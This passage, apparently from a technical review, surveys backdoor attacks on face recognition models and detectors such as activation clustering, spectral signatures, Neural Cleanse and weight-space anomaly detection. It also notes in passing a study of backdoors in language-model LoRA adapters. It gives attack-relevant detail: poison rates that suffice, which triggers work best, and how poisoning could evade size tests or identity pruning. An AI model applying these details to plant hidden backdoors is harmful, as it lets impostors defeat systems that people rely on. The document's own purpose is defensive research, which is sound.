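Neither step has happened when a buyer examines the model, so there is no suspicious record to find. Even a tester who guessed the trigger could miss the backdoor. If one volunteer wore it, the system might fail to recognise that volunteer, which could look like an ordinary error caused by a hat or glasses. The false match appears only when the tester compares two different people who are both wearing the trigger.

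This plan is also inconvenient for the attackers. The insider has to enrol wearing the trigger, which a supervisor could prevent by asking people to remove hats and glasses. The insider's face would probably not match the stored record without the trigger, so the insider would have to wear the trigger every day or arrange a second record. An operator could therefore photograph all users again without accessories and investigate anyone who failed to match. Le Roux and colleagues suggest future research on detecting poisoned embeddings in the gallery itself.

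An insider can also do this without a backdoored model. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024) describes the optimised mask mentioned earlier, which any attacker can use to gain access once a single record has been poisoned. The paper tests the attack on six face recognition models, five commercial face authentication services and three internet-connected devices. An earlier attack in Unnervik's survey also tampered with enrolment, using stripes of projected light, and succeeded between 16% and 88% of the time. Inspecting the model would not reveal either attack, because the tampering is in the gallery.

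### Are open-set backdoors also harder to plant?

Defenders would have less to worry about if open-set models were also hard to backdoor. The results of three sets of experiments on this question seem at first to conflict.

Unnervik ran the largest study of one-to-one backdoors. He chose 16 celebrities from CASIA-WebFace and used ArcFace to train a separate FaceNet model for every ordered pair of impostor and victim, 240 models in total. He planted each backdoor by poisoning the data, with a checkerboard on the impostor's cheek as the trigger. He applied the standard described earlier, which requires at least 80% on all four measures.

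According to the thesis's tables, 94 of the 240 models (39%) met this standard. When training went wrong, the model usually either failed to learn the backdoor or stopped recognising the impostor or the victim in ordinary photographs. Some models alternated between these two failures during training.

The attack's success depended heavily on who the impostor and victim were. It succeeded in 11 of 15 models with each of Brandy Norwood, Regina King and Tia Carrere as the victim, but never with Jonathan Tucker or Preity Zinta. Tucker was also the least effective impostor, with one success in 15.

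The number of photographs per person seems to explain part of this. Attacks worked best for people with about 100 photographs and less well for people with many more or many fewer. With too few, the model cannot learn to tell the person apart from everyone else. Unnervik is less sure why too many would hurt, but he suspects that training is harder when the impostor and the victim have very different numbers of photographs. The average person in the collection has only about 50, fewer than the best number for the attacker.

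The number of photographs of each person may also explain an apparent effect of ethnicity. Attacks in which both people were Black succeeded in 11 of 12 models, but the four Black celebrities in the study had between 134 and 492 photographs each. Unnervik also judged ethnicity by eye and had only four people in each group, so the result is weak evidence that ethnicity matters.

In a smaller experiment, he compared four triggers:

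| Trigger | Size | Successful models |
|---|---|---|
| Black flower on the skin | Medium | 7 of 7 |
| Checkerboard | Medium | 3 of 5 |
| Black and white square | Small | 1 of 5 |
| Bruce Lee's eyebrow | Small | 0 of 3 |

The larger triggers clearly worked better. Unnervik suggests that the flower did best because its curves resemble shapes that a face recognition network already detects, whereas the checkerboard forces the network to learn a pattern that serves no other purpose. Seven models are too few to settle the question, but if he is right, a natural-looking trigger may be easier to plant as well as harder for a guard to notice.

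Voth and colleagues tested whether backdoors designed for closed-set models still work when the system compares embeddings. They trained backdoored versions of four face recognition models to distinguish 5 to 100 people, then compared faces using the models' embeddings. The table shows results on Labeled Faces in the Wild for models trained on 100 people, with digitally added sunglasses as the trigger. The threshold allows one false match per 1,000 comparisons.

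| Model | Genuine pairs rejected | Triggered comparisons that failed to match |
|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 57.5% | 81.1% |
| ArcFace | 59.1% | 29.5% |
| MagFace | 77.3% | 93.1% |
| QMagFace | 75.6% | 92.7% |

The trigger worked fairly often only in the ArcFace model. That model also rejected more than half of all genuine pairs, so an operator would be unlikely to keep using it.

The small training lists are probably part of the reason. FaceNet rejected 91.1% of genuine pairs after training on 5 people and 57.5% after training on 100. A network trained to separate so few people will probably compare strangers poorly, with or without a backdoor. These results are therefore weak evidence of what happens when an attacker poisons the much larger dataset used to train a commercial extractor.

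Voth and colleagues instead developed a loss function called Feature Stabilized Trigger Loss. Dane (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, describes an earlier version in which one part rewards normal behaviour on ordinary photographs and the other rewards the attacker's result when the trigger is present. Dane found the method highly effective and argued that defences against closed-set attacks do not apply to real systems, because those attacks stop working there. However, the attacker has to control the training to use this loss.

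Le Roux and colleagues showed that an attacker does not need that control. They poisoned the training data for five extractor designs, which were trained with three margin losses on a large collection of faces. In the main test, 5% of the images carried the trigger and a false label. One trigger was a patch of 15 by 15 random pixels in the corner of the face, covering less than 2% of the image. In all five extractors, images of two different people almost always matched when both carried the trigger.

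The models still performed normally on other faces. At a threshold that allows one false match in 10,000 comparisons, the clean ResNet50 extractor rejected 10.6% of genuine pairs, and the version with the patch backdoor rejected 11.0%. That difference is too small for a buyer to tell which model has the backdoor.

The attack also worked with far fewer poisoned images. In one extractor, the success rate stayed above 99% when only 0.05% of the images were poisoned, but fell to between 0.4% and 4.2% at 0.01%. Le Roux and colleagues attribute the sudden drop to training in batches of 1,024 images. A poisoned image appears in about every second batch at 0.05% but in only about one batch in ten at 0.01%, and the model seems to forget the trigger between those batches.

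The paper recommends limiting the number of photographs per person. In a collection of five million, a poison rate of 0.05% means 2,500 false photographs under one name. A limit of 500 per person would cut the rate to 0.01%, at which the backdoor failed in the paper's test. An attacker might get around the limit by spreading the poison across several names, which the test did not cover.

Poisoning with true labels was less reliable. In the four extractors that trained properly, the small patch succeeded at most 7% of the time, and a faint wave pattern over the whole face succeeded 6% to 84% of the time. A patterned mask, tested on one extractor, worked every time. An attacker who wants to avoid false labels may therefore have to use a much more conspicuous trigger.

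### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the type of backdoor. For an all-to-one backdoor, the model has to learn the simple rule of ignoring the face whenever the trigger is present. A one-to-one backdoor depends on both the trigger and a particular face, and the model also has to keep recognising the impostor and the victim in ordinary photographs.

A one-to-one attack also has fewer photographs to poison. Unnervik poisoned copies of only the impostor's own training photographs. An impostor with 50 photographs would have about 35 in the training portion, or 0.01% of its roughly 350,000 images. Le Roux and colleagues' all-to-one backdoor failed at that rate. The two groups trained their models differently, so the rates are not strictly comparable, but a shortage of poisoned examples could help explain why the attack worked so poorly for impostors with very few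 photographs.

The attackers also had different access. Unnervik and Le Roux and colleagues changed the labels and photographs, while Voth and colleagues needed control of the loss function for their successful attack. Their failed attacks started from small closed-set models, whereas Le Roux and colleagues poisoned the training of full-sized extractors. The later result from Le Roux and colleagues means that an attacker who can only supply photographs is a realistic threat to open-set systems.

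The researchers also counted success differently. Unnervik rejects a model if even one of the four measures is 79%. Le Roux and colleagues report the share of triggered pairs that match, so an attack that works 79% of the time scores 79%. They also tested people outside the training data, while Unnervik tested new photographs of people in it. His four measures don't cover whether someone else wearing the trigger can pass for the victim, so some of the 94 successful backdoors may work for more people than he intended.

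### The limits of a master key

A master-face backdoor would work without an insider, because the triggered face would match people who had enrolled normally. Le Roux and colleagues tried to create one by either giving triggered photographs random labels or changing the training loss to pull triggered embeddings towards those of ordinary faces. The success rate never exceeded 15.2%. It stayed below 7% in four of the five extractors, and the highest rates came from the models that had trained least well.

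Geometry offers a likely explanation. A good extractor spreads people out, so that two strangers' embeddings are nearly at right angles. If a single embedding has a similarity of at least t to each of n people whose embeddings are exactly at right angles to one another, then:

n × t² ≤ 1

At a cosine similarity threshold of 0.4, one face can match at most 6 identities whose embeddings are all at right angles to each other. Real embeddings are not exactly at right angles, so the limit is looser in practice, but one face still cannot match everyone in a large gallery. This limit need not apply to the Siamese network in the original master-face attack, because that network learned its own way of comparing two images.

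Even a backdoor with a low success rate could matter when a system searches a whole gallery. If a triggered face had a 1% chance of matching each record, a search of 10,000 records would return about 100 matches. But the attacker could not choose whom to impersonate, and an operator would probably notice so many matches for one face.

Le Roux and colleagues trained models with random labels in a failed attempt to create master-face backdoors. When they compared two triggered faces in these models, different people matched between 95.5% and 100% of the time. The models probably place all triggered faces together because random labels give them no way to learn who is behind the trigger. An attacker who fails to create a master face may therefore still have a working all-to-one backdoor, and needs only an insider to use it.

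## Do detectors built for a fixed set of classes work on face recognition?

Two families of backdoor detectors assume that a model chooses from a fixed list of classes. One searches the training data for poisoned images, and the other searches the finished model for a pattern that could be a trigger. If a face recognition model outputs only embeddings, a developer who has the training photographs can still search them for poisoned images. The trigger searches are harder to adapt because they need a list of possible victims. Even on face models with a fixed list of identities, detectors from both families did poorly when the triggers were real objects such as sunglasses and tattoos.

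### Splitting each person's photographs into two groups

A backdoored model can give a poisoned photograph and a genuine one the same label for different reasons. It identifies a genuine photograph of Atkinson by his face, but it labels a poisoned photograph of Lee as Atkinson because the image combines Lee's face with the trigger. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) proposed looking for that difference in the network's activations, the internal values it computes for each image.

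The defender trains a model on the untrusted data, runs every training image through it and records the activations of the last hidden layer. For each label, the defender then compresses each image's activations to about ten numbers and uses the k-means algorithm to split the images into two groups, so that each image is closer to its own group's average than to the other's. If an attacker has poisoned the label, one group should contain the genuine images and the other the poisoned ones.

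K-means always returns two groups, even for clean data, so the defender has to tell a real division from an arbitrary one. Chen and colleagues tried three tests:

- **Group size.** Clean data tends to split roughly in half, while poison usually forms a smaller group of its own.
- **Silhouette score.** This is close to 1 when the two groups are tight and far apart, and close to 0 when they overlap.
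- **Retraining.** The defender trains a new model without the suspicious group and uses it to label the removed images. The score is the number of images that keep their old label divided by the number that go to the most common other label.

For example, suppose the defender removes 100 photographs from Atkinson's file, and the new model labels 5 of them as Atkinson and 90 as Lee. The retraining score is 5/90, or about 0.06, so the photographs count as poisoned because the score is below 1.

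The table gives the ranges for ten classes of handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews, each tested with and without poison.

| Test | Poisoned classes | Clean classes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of images in the smaller group | 9–29% | 30–47% |
| Silhouette score | 0.09–0.33 | 0.07–0.11 |
| Retraining score | 0–0.13 | 3.5–315.5 |

Retraining separated the two cases by a wide margin, but their silhouette scores overlapped. When 10% of the digits were poisoned, clustering the network's activations told poisoned images from genuine ones with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. The method made no mistakes on the traffic signs or the film reviews.

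Subtler triggers are harder to find. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* reports that poisoned and clean images do not separate well when the trigger is a single pixel in an image from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes.

Activation clustering doesn't need a classification head, so in an open-set face model the defender can cluster the embeddings. But the method needs the poisoned photographs and their labels. A developer who gathered photographs from untrusted sources has both, while a buyer usually has neither. Unnervik points out that publishing the training set would not solve this, because a dishonest seller could leave out the poisoned images and the buyer couldn't check.

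A developer may still have trouble detecting the backdoor if too much of the victim's file is poison. The size test looks for a small group, and the silhouette test treats the smaller group as the poisoned one. Face backdoors can easily break that assumption. In a one-to-one attack, an attacker might copy an impostor's 35 training photographs into the file of a victim who also has 35. The file would then split evenly, and the size test treats an even split as a sign of clean data.

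An all-to-one attack can make the poisoned photographs the larger group. Poisoning 5% of a collection of five million images puts 250,000 false photographs under one name. If that person has only 100 genuine photographs, a developer who discards the smaller group would remove those and keep the poison. Counting the photographs under each name would reveal an attack this crude.

The retraining test doesn't depend on these proportions. In a one-to-one attack, the new model would probably label the removed photographs as the impostor, who is also in the training data. All-to-one poison is harder to score. The removed photographs may show 1,000 different people, so no other name would come up more than a few times, and the score would be a ratio of two very small numbers. Poison with true labels would pass the test, because those photographs do show the victim.

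Retraining also takes a lot of computation. It is practical for a small digit classifier, but a face model trained on 10,575 people has 10,575 files to check. Chen and colleagues also suggest showing a reviewer a sheet of thumbnails from each group. This may work better for faces than any of the scores, since a reviewer can often quickly see that a file contains two different people.

### Scoring photographs along one direction

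Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, give each image a score instead of sorting images into groups. They also start from a model trained on the untrusted data and take one label at a time. The method finds the direction in which that label's internal values vary the most, then measures how far each image lies from the average along that direction:

score of image i = ((rᵢ − r̄) · v)²

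Here rᵢ is the list of internal values for image i, r̄ is the average list for the label, and v is the direction of greatest variation, with length 1. A few poisoned images that lie far from the genuine ones increase the variation in their direction, so v tends to point towards them and they get high scores.

Suppose Atkinson's file holds ten photographs and the network represents each with only two numbers. The first number is 1 for the eight genuine photographs and 6 for the two poisoned ones. The second is 1 for half of each group and −1 for the other half. The average is (2, 0), and the photographs vary most in the first number, so v is (1, 0). Each genuine photograph scores (1 − 2)² = 1, and each poisoned one scores (6 − 2)² = 16.

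The defender has to assume an upper limit on the share of poisoned examples. The method then discards one and a half times that share of the examples under each label, starting with the highest scores, and trains a new model on the rest. With a limit of 20%, the defender in the example would discard the two poisoned photographs and one genuine one.

Like the size test, this method can fail when poisoned photographs are more than a small minority. With eight poisoned photographs and two genuine ones, the average moves to (5, 0), so the genuine photographs score 16 and the poisoned ones score 1. With five of each, all ten score 6.25.

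Tran and colleagues prove that the method works if the two groups are far enough apart:

(distance between the group averages)² ≥ 6σ² / ε

In this formula, ε is the share of poison, and σ² is an upper limit on either group's variance in any direction. At 10% poison, the two groups' averages have to be at least 7.7σ apart. At 1%, the required distance rises to 24.5σ, so the condition is harder to meet when poison is rare. The method can still work when the condition isn't met.

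Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 poisoned images to a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000, using single pixels and small X and L shapes as triggers. The method removed every poisoned image in nine of the 16 runs in the main results. In the worst run it left 57 of 250, but after retraining, the trigger worked only 2% of the time, compared with 1.2% for a clean model.

The method needs only internal values and labels, so a developer can apply it to face embeddings, but it would discard many good photographs. With the limit set at 10%, it removes 15% of every person's file, or about 75,000 photographs from a collection of nearly 500,000, even if the attacker poisoned only one file.

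Face datasets may also have too few images per person. For finite data, the proof requires a number of images per label that grows with the length of the embedding. For a 512-dimensional embedding and 10% poison, that is tens of thousands of images, ignoring a constant the proof doesn't specify. CASIA-WebFace has about 50 images per person on average. The method may well work with far fewer images than the proof requires, but with only 50, a few unusual photographs could determine the main direction. A profile view or a childhood picture might then score higher than the poison.

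Experiments with merged classes give some reason to expect poisoned faces to stand out. Chen and colleagues suggest that a network keeps poison separate because it has learned to distinguish the class the poison came from, but has not had to learn the differences within a class. When they merged 7s, 8s and 9s into one class, clustering still separated the poison almost perfectly. Spectral signatures also worked when Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs.

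Photographs of one person vary in age, pose and glasses, and a face extractor learns to distinguish thousands of people. But a margin loss pulls all photographs labelled as the same person towards one direction, including the poisoned ones, so a model that has learned the backdoor well may leave little distance between the clean and poisoned photographs. Experiments on digits and small photographs don't show which effect would be stronger for faces.

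### Reconstructing the trigger

A buyer without the training data can search the model for the trigger instead. The best-known method, *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019), relies on the idea that a backdoor creates a shortcut. Getting a clean model to classify every face as Atkinson should take a large change to each image, but a small patch may be enough if the model has an all-to-one backdoor that targets him.

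The defender takes a set of clean photographs and searches for one mask and one pattern that make the model label all of them as a chosen person. In the notation used earlier for adding a trigger, the search minimises:

loss(model((1 − m) * x + m * p), t) + λ × size of m

The loss is low when the model labels the altered photograph x as person t. The size of the mask m is the sum of its values, so the second part favours small patches, and λ controls how much size matters. The defender averages the loss over all the photographs, adjusts m and p step by step to lower the total, and then repeats the search for every other person.

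The defender then looks for a name with an unusually small mask. Suppose a model recognises five people and the masks cover 100, 110, 95, 105 and 20 pixels. The sizes differ from their median, 100, by 0, 10, 5, 5 and 80 pixels, and the median of those differences is 5. Multiplying by 1.4826, a standard correction that makes the result comparable to a standard deviation, gives 7.4. The smallest mask is 80 pixels below the median, so its score is 80/7.4, or about 10.8. A score above 2 counts as a sign of a backdoor.

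If the smallest mask covered 90 pixels instead, its score would be only 1.3, and the model would pass. A large trigger can escape detection because it is no easier to find than an ordinary change that turns one person into another.

This rule also becomes less reliable as the list of names grows. If the mask sizes in a clean model followed a bell curve, about 2.3% would fall far enough below the median to score above 2. With 10,575 names, that would produce about 240 false alarms. To avoid them, the defender would need a stricter threshold, which would miss more real backdoors.

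Neural Cleanse needs names both for its search, which aims for a name t, and for its outlier rule, which compares the results across names. The search also looks for one pattern that works on every face. This suits all-to-one backdoors but, for the reasons given earlier, would probably miss a one-to-one backdoor. Unnervik writes in a survey that the method seems to expect a one-to-one backdoor, but Wang describes the attacker's behaviour as occurring on any input with the trigger in *Neural Clense*, a set of slides about the method.

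Two later methods relax some of these requirements. One is DeepInspect, which Unnervik lists as needing neither the training data nor any other clean images. It recovers stand-in images from the model itself, then searches for triggers. This is a modest gain for faces, since a defender can usually find clean photographs in public collections, and DeepInspect still depends on the list of names. Unnervik makes a similar point about the TrojanNN attack, whose first step reconstructs a face for each name and so works only on a model with a classification layer.

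Another weakness of earlier searches is that they look only for a fixed pattern in the image. They therefore miss triggers that change an image's style, and would probably miss the photo filters described earlier. FeatureRE, the method Wang, Mei and colleagues present in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, searches for the trigger in the network's internal features instead.

That seems a better fit for face recognition, since an embedding is a list of learned features. But FeatureRE still requires a known target output for the trigger, and Unnervik lists it among the methods designed for all-to-one backdoors. He concludes that Neural Cleanse, DeepInspect and FeatureRE all need a classification layer and, as described, are unsuitable for open-set models. They are also slow, because each search computes gradients through the whole network for many images and many possible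 outputs.

### Tests with glasses, tattoos and tape

Wenger and colleagues tested activation clustering, spectral signatures, Neural Cleanse and the run-time detector STRIP on their closed-set face models, which had to choose among ten volunteers. Researchers had previously evaluated these methods only on digital triggers. In this study, a quarter of the training images carried a real object as the trigger. For each object, Wenger's team averaged the results over all ten possible victims.

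| Trigger | Backdoored models found by Neural Cleanse | Poisoned images found by spectral signatures | Poisoned images found by activation clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured dot stickers | 60% | 44% | 43% |
| White tape | 30% | 41% | 41% |
| Sunglasses | 10% | 41% | 47% |
| Face tattoo, outline | 0% | 43% | 54% |
| Face tattoo, filled in | 0% | 44% | 48% |
| Bandana | 0% | 45% | 42% |

Neural Cleanse missed about five out of six backdoored models. Trigger size may explain part of this, since a bandana covers much of the face. But the tattoos were about as small as the earrings, and Neural Cleanse found none of the tattoo backdoors. A real object also changes position and angle from one photograph to the next, whereas Neural Cleanse searches for a single fixed pattern. With only ten names, the outlier rule has few masks to compare. The method is also sensitive to its settings, and it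 might have found more of the backdoors with different ones.

The two data searches found less than half of the poison in nearly every test. Wenger and colleagues removed the images that spectral signatures flagged and retrained the models, but the attack success rate fell by less than 2%. This small drop isn't surprising, because if the victim's file held about 143 poisoned images, removing 43% of them would leave about 80. In a much larger collection, 57 had been enough to plant the purple sunglasses backdoor.

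Activation clustering also wrongly flagged between 58% and 74% of the clean images, a higher rate than for the poisoned images.

Wenger and colleagues attribute the failures to the physical triggers. The data searches rely on poisoned and clean images activating different neurons, but with these triggers the two sets of neurons overlapped heavily, and the correlation between their activations ranged from 0.33 to 0.86. They suggest that the model already represents real objects such as sunglasses because similar features occur in ordinary photographs, while an artificial pixel pattern stands out more.

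This explanation is plausible, but the unusual training set may also be responsible. About three quarters of the victim's file was poison, and both data searches are designed for files where poison is a minority. Spectral signatures caught between 41% and 45% of the poison, which looks close to chance. If the researchers set the limit at the true poisoning rate of 25%, the method discarded 37.5% of each file, and choosing photographs at random would have caught the same share of the poison.

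The false alarms from activation clustering also fit this explanation, because the smaller group in the victim's file would have been the genuine photographs. A fairer test would put a few dozen photographs of people in real sunglasses into a file with several hundred genuine ones. If the data searches failed there too, the triggers would be the more likely cause.

Neural Cleanse doesn't examine the training data, so the proportion of poisoned data can't skew its results in the same way. Its poor performance is therefore stronger evidence that physical triggers are hard to detect.

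### Keeping or rebuilding the classification layer

If the trigger searches fail on embedding models because these models have no output classes, a developer could restore the classes by keeping the original classification head after training and supplying it with the model.

Neural Cleanse could detect an all-to-one backdoor planted with false labels if it is run on the model's original classification head. That head still contains a direction for the name the attacker gave the poisoned images, and triggered faces land near that direction. For each name in the head, Neural Cleanse would search for a small pattern that makes the model assign faces to that name. An unusually small pattern for any name would be a reason to reject the model, even though none of those people will ever enrol.

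But the buyer would have to trust the seller's head. A malicious seller could delete the poisoned name from it, and the buyer would be unlikely to notice 10,574 names instead of 10,575. The original head also wouldn't help detect one-to-one backdoors or backdoors made by editing the weights.

A buyer could instead build a new head from the average embeddings of the people already enrolled. The limits of such a list, described earlier, still apply. Another problem with an all-to-one backdoor is that the region the attacker reserved for triggered faces may not be close to anyone in the gallery before the insider enrols.

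The search might still find a backdoor by accident, because a closed-set head assigns every face one of its known names. If the trigger moves all faces into one small region of the embedding space, the head may assign most of them the nearest name. Neural Cleanse would then find a small pattern for that name, even though the person has nothing to do with the attack. However, strangers' embeddings are nearly at right angles to each other, so many names would be almost equally far from the region, and small differences between the triggered faces could scatter them across several names. Only an experiment could show how often the search would reveal a backdoor this way.

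A test by Wenger and colleagues suggests some caution about rebuilding the head. They made their models in a similar way, by taking face networks already trained on other people, replacing the last layer with a new one for the ten volunteers, and retraining the last two layers. Neural Cleanse had a complete list of only ten names to search, yet it still missed most of the backdoors. The comparison is imperfect, because the researchers planted the backdoor while training the new layer, whereas a buyer would add a new layer to an extractor that already contained a backdoor. But restoring the names would at best give Neural Cleanse the same advantages it had in that test.

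### Removing suspicious identities during training

According to Le Roux and colleagues, the only earlier study of all-to-one backdoors in margin-trained extractors warned that no defence existed for open-set face recognition. Le Roux and colleagues propose early identity pruning, which removes the identities that a model learns fastest when trained from scratch. They suspect that a poisoned identity is among these because a simple patch is easier to learn than the fine details of a face.

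For each identity, the training program counts how many photographs the model has processed and how many it has identified correctly. Every 500 batches, it removes the identity with the highest share of correct answers and resets the counts. With 1,024 images per batch, removing all ten identities takes about 5.1 million images. The paper's pseudocode instead selects the identity with the lowest share, so anyone implementing the method should follow the text.

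The attack had already stopped working by batch 3,000, when the program could have removed at most six identities. The model lost whatever it had learned of the backdoor once the poisoned photographs were gone.

Early identity pruning avoids the main weakness of the data searches. It removes an entire identity, so it doesn't have to decide which of that identity's photographs are poisoned, and it works even when almost all of them are. It also needs no clean reference data or second round of training.

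The defence has only been shown to work in a narrow setting, though. Le Roux and colleagues planted the backdoors in their main experiments by fine-tuning clean extractors. Such a model already recognises the genuine identities, so it may no longer learn a poisoned identity at a noticeably different speed. A developer who fine-tunes a clean public model on untrusted photographs may therefore get less protection.

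Other ways of poisoning the data could also evade this method. When Le Roux and colleagues gave triggered photographs random labels, the resulting models could still be used for all-to-one attacks. Random labels spread the poisoned photographs across many identities, so there is no single poisoned identity to remove. One-to-one backdoors may also be difficult to catch. The victim is unlikely to be among the identities learned fastest, because the photographs under the victim's label include genuine ones as well as poisoned ones, and Unnervik's models often had trouble learning this kind of backdoor at all.

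The program also removes ten identities even when none is poisoned, so it gives no warning of an attack. To find out whether someone tampered with the data, a developer would have to look through the ten removed files. That is far less work than checking thousands, and a file of different people with the same patch on their faces would be easy to recognise.

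## Can a model's weights or embedding space reveal a backdoor before it is used?

A buyer who downloads a finished feature extractor has its weights and can compute an embedding for any image, but has no training photographs to search and no list of identities for Neural Cleanse to test. Some detectors compare the weights, or the model's responses to test images, with those of other models. Others search the embedding space for a region to which an attacker may have mapped all the triggered images.

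Weight-based and embedding-based detectors have both achieved nearly perfect scores in the laboratory. The perfect score on face recognition models came from a weight-based detector, which did much worse when its developer trained more of the network.

### Comparing weights with those of clean models

Unnervik and Marcel (2022), in *An anomaly detection approach for backdoored neural networks*, treat a backdoored model as an outlier. Model sellers often name the architecture and public dataset they used. A defender can repeat that training many times on clean data and measure how much the weights vary between runs. If the seller's weights fall well outside that range, the seller may have also trained on other data.

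A large network has many layers, so the defender first has to decide which ones to inspect. In a small experiment, Unnervik fine-tuned two face networks on data that included a one-pixel trigger and measured how much each layer changed. The changes were concentrated near the output. But he compared each network with its own state before fine-tuning, so the result can't separate the effect of the backdoor from that of fine-tuning.

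The detector examines one layer at a time:

1. The defender trains a set of clean networks with the seller's architecture and dataset. Unnervik and Marcel fitted their detector to 18.
2. The defender cuts the layer's weights into vectors. FaceNet's last linear layer turns 1,792 values into a 512-number embedding, so its weights form a table of 512 by 1,792. This gives either 1,792 vectors, one for each input, or 512 vectors, one for each number in the embedding. The researchers tried both.
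3. Principal component analysis shortens the vectors by keeping the directions in which they vary most. Keeping 95% of the variation took 76 numbers per vector when the researchers grouped the weights by input, and 297 when they grouped them by output.
4. The defender fits a Gaussian mixture, which describes the vectors as a collection of bell-shaped clusters.

The mixture assigns a probability to each vector x in the seller's model:

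P(x) = ω₁ N(x; μ₁, Σ₁) + ω₂ N(x; μ₂, Σ₂) + …

Each term describes one cluster, with centre μ, spread Σ and share ω of the vectors. N is the bell curve. The detector multiplies the probabilities of all the vectors and flags the model if the product falls below a threshold.

Suppose each vector were a single number, and one of them averaged 0.50 in the clean networks with a standard deviation of 0.02. A value of 0.60, five standard deviations out, would be about 270,000 times less probable than 0.50. But with 1,792 numbers, ordinary variation typically changes the product of their probabilities by a factor of about ten trillion, so one odd vector would not stand out. To be detectable, a backdoor has to disturb many vectors, or a few very strongly.

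The method does not need a trigger, poisoned photographs, a list of possible victims or a classification head. This removes the main obstacles to examining an open-set model, including having to search for a trigger across millions of impostor and victim pairs.

Unnervik and Marcel evaluated the detector using 30 clean and 22 backdoored FaceNets, all fine-tuned on CASIA-WebFace. Each backdoor was one-to-one, with a randomly chosen impostor and victim. The trigger varied across half of the backdoored networks, and was a checkerboard, a flower, a small white square or an eyebrow. In the other half, the trigger's position varied. The 12 clean networks not used to fit the detector served as the clean test cases.

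The detector scored an area under the curve (AUC) of 1.0 on both halves of the test, with either grouping of the weights. AUC is the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Twelve clean networks are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A detector that wrongly flagged 20% of clean networks would have about a 7% chance of flagging none of the twelve. The AUC also shows only that some threshold separated these networks. Unnervik and Marcel did not choose a threshold in advance because they had too few networks to set some aside for choosing it.

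The training setup probably helped detection too. All the networks started from the same published weights, and training changed only the last linear layer and the small normalisation layer after it, so the backdoor had to fit almost entirely into the layer that the detector examined. The best mixture had exactly one cluster per vector, which the researchers took as a sign that separate training runs converge on similar weights. A simpler explanation may be that each vector stayed close to its starting point, which was the same in every network.

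The training loss is also a possible confound because it gave extra weight to photographs of the impostor and the victim. A clean network is trained without this weighting, so the detector may have responded partly to the weighting and not only to the backdoor.

### What happened when training changed more layers

Unnervik later repeated the test with the ArcFace loss and fine-tuned the last convolution layer, the linear layer that produces the embedding, and the ArcFace head. He trained 193 clean networks, 135 to fit the detector and 58 to test it. Of 60 backdoored networks, 18 met his standards for accuracy and attack success, 11 with the checkerboard and 7 with the white square.

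| Layer | How the weights were grouped | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Last convolution layer | By filter | 0.78 |
| Embedding layer | By input | 0.55 |
| Embedding layer | By output | 0.57 |
| ArcFace head | By input | 0.63 |
| ArcFace head | By identity | 0.45 |

The four lower scores are hard to distinguish from chance with only 18 backdoored networks. Even with the convolution layer, the detector would rank a clean and a backdoored network in the wrong order 22% of the time. A defender would not know beforehand to trust this layer.

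Unnervik suspects that the backdoor spreads out as more layers change, leaving less of it in any one of them. The clean networks also seem to have varied more in the second test, and that variation can hide a backdoor that would stand out among nearly identical networks. When he grouped the embedding layer's weights by input, 76 of 512 directions captured 95% of the variation in the first test, compared with 471 in the second.

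He also wonders whether principal component analysis discards the evidence, because it keeps the directions in which clean networks vary most, while a backdoor might show up best in a direction where they hardly vary. For the ArcFace head, the detector may have been too crude. Grouping by identity gives 10,575 vectors per network, and the best mixture might have needed about 10,000 clusters, but his servers could handle only 2,048.

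The second test changed the loss function, the layers and the number of networks at once, so it can't show which change mattered most. Still, its results make the first test's perfect score a poor guide to how well the detector would work on a model from an unknown seller.

The amount of training is another problem. Fine-tuning a few layers 18 or 135 times is manageable, but an extractor trained from scratch would require that many full training runs. A buyer who could do that would already have a clean model and wouldn't need the seller's. The method makes more sense for a testing laboratory or a model marketplace, and Unnervik describes it as a possible tool for model forensics.

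Even a laboratory would need the clean training data, which sellers often withhold. Sellers also rarely disclose every training setting, such as how they changed the learning rate or altered the photographs. If the laboratory guessed these settings wrong, an honest seller's model could look like an outlier.

### Reading weights without reference models

Some newer methods try to avoid retraining. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) needs no images. It calculates statistics for each class directly from the weights, such as their average, their spread, and how far the class's weight vector points away from the others. In a face recognition model, those vectors are in the classification head, so the method might be useful to a buyer who has the original head, but it can't be used on an extractor alone.

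*Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) reports perfect separation of clean and poisoned adapters for three families of language models. An adapter is a small file of weight changes that a user adds to an existing model. Because it contains only the changes, detecting a backdoor in it is much easier than in a face extractor. If a seller fine-tuned a public extractor, a defender could subtract the public weights and examine the difference in a similar way. The result may not carry over, however, because language models and face extractors learn very different things.

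### Training a classifier to recognise backdoored models

A defender can also train a classifier on examples of clean and backdoored models. In *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019) call their version Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD). "Trojan" is another word for a backdoor.

The defender trains 2,048 clean reference models and 2,048 backdoored ones. For each backdoor, a program randomly picks the trigger's shape, position, pattern and transparency, along with the target class and the share of poisoned data. The defender runs the same ten test inputs through every model and joins each model's outputs into one list, which has 100 numbers for a model with ten classes. The defender then trains a much smaller network, the meta-classifier, to predict from this list whether a model has a backdoor.

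The test inputs start as random noise. Training adjusts them together with the meta-classifier so that clean and backdoored models respond to them differently. The defender needs only black-box access to run the ten inputs through a new model and check it.

The table shows the AUC on handwritten digits and on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. The last row shows a version of MNTD trained only on clean models.

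| Method | Digits, patch | Digits, overlay | Photographs, patch | Photographs, overlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNTD | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Neural Cleanse | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| MNTD, clean models only | 0.62 | 0.50 or less | 0.64 | 0.74 |

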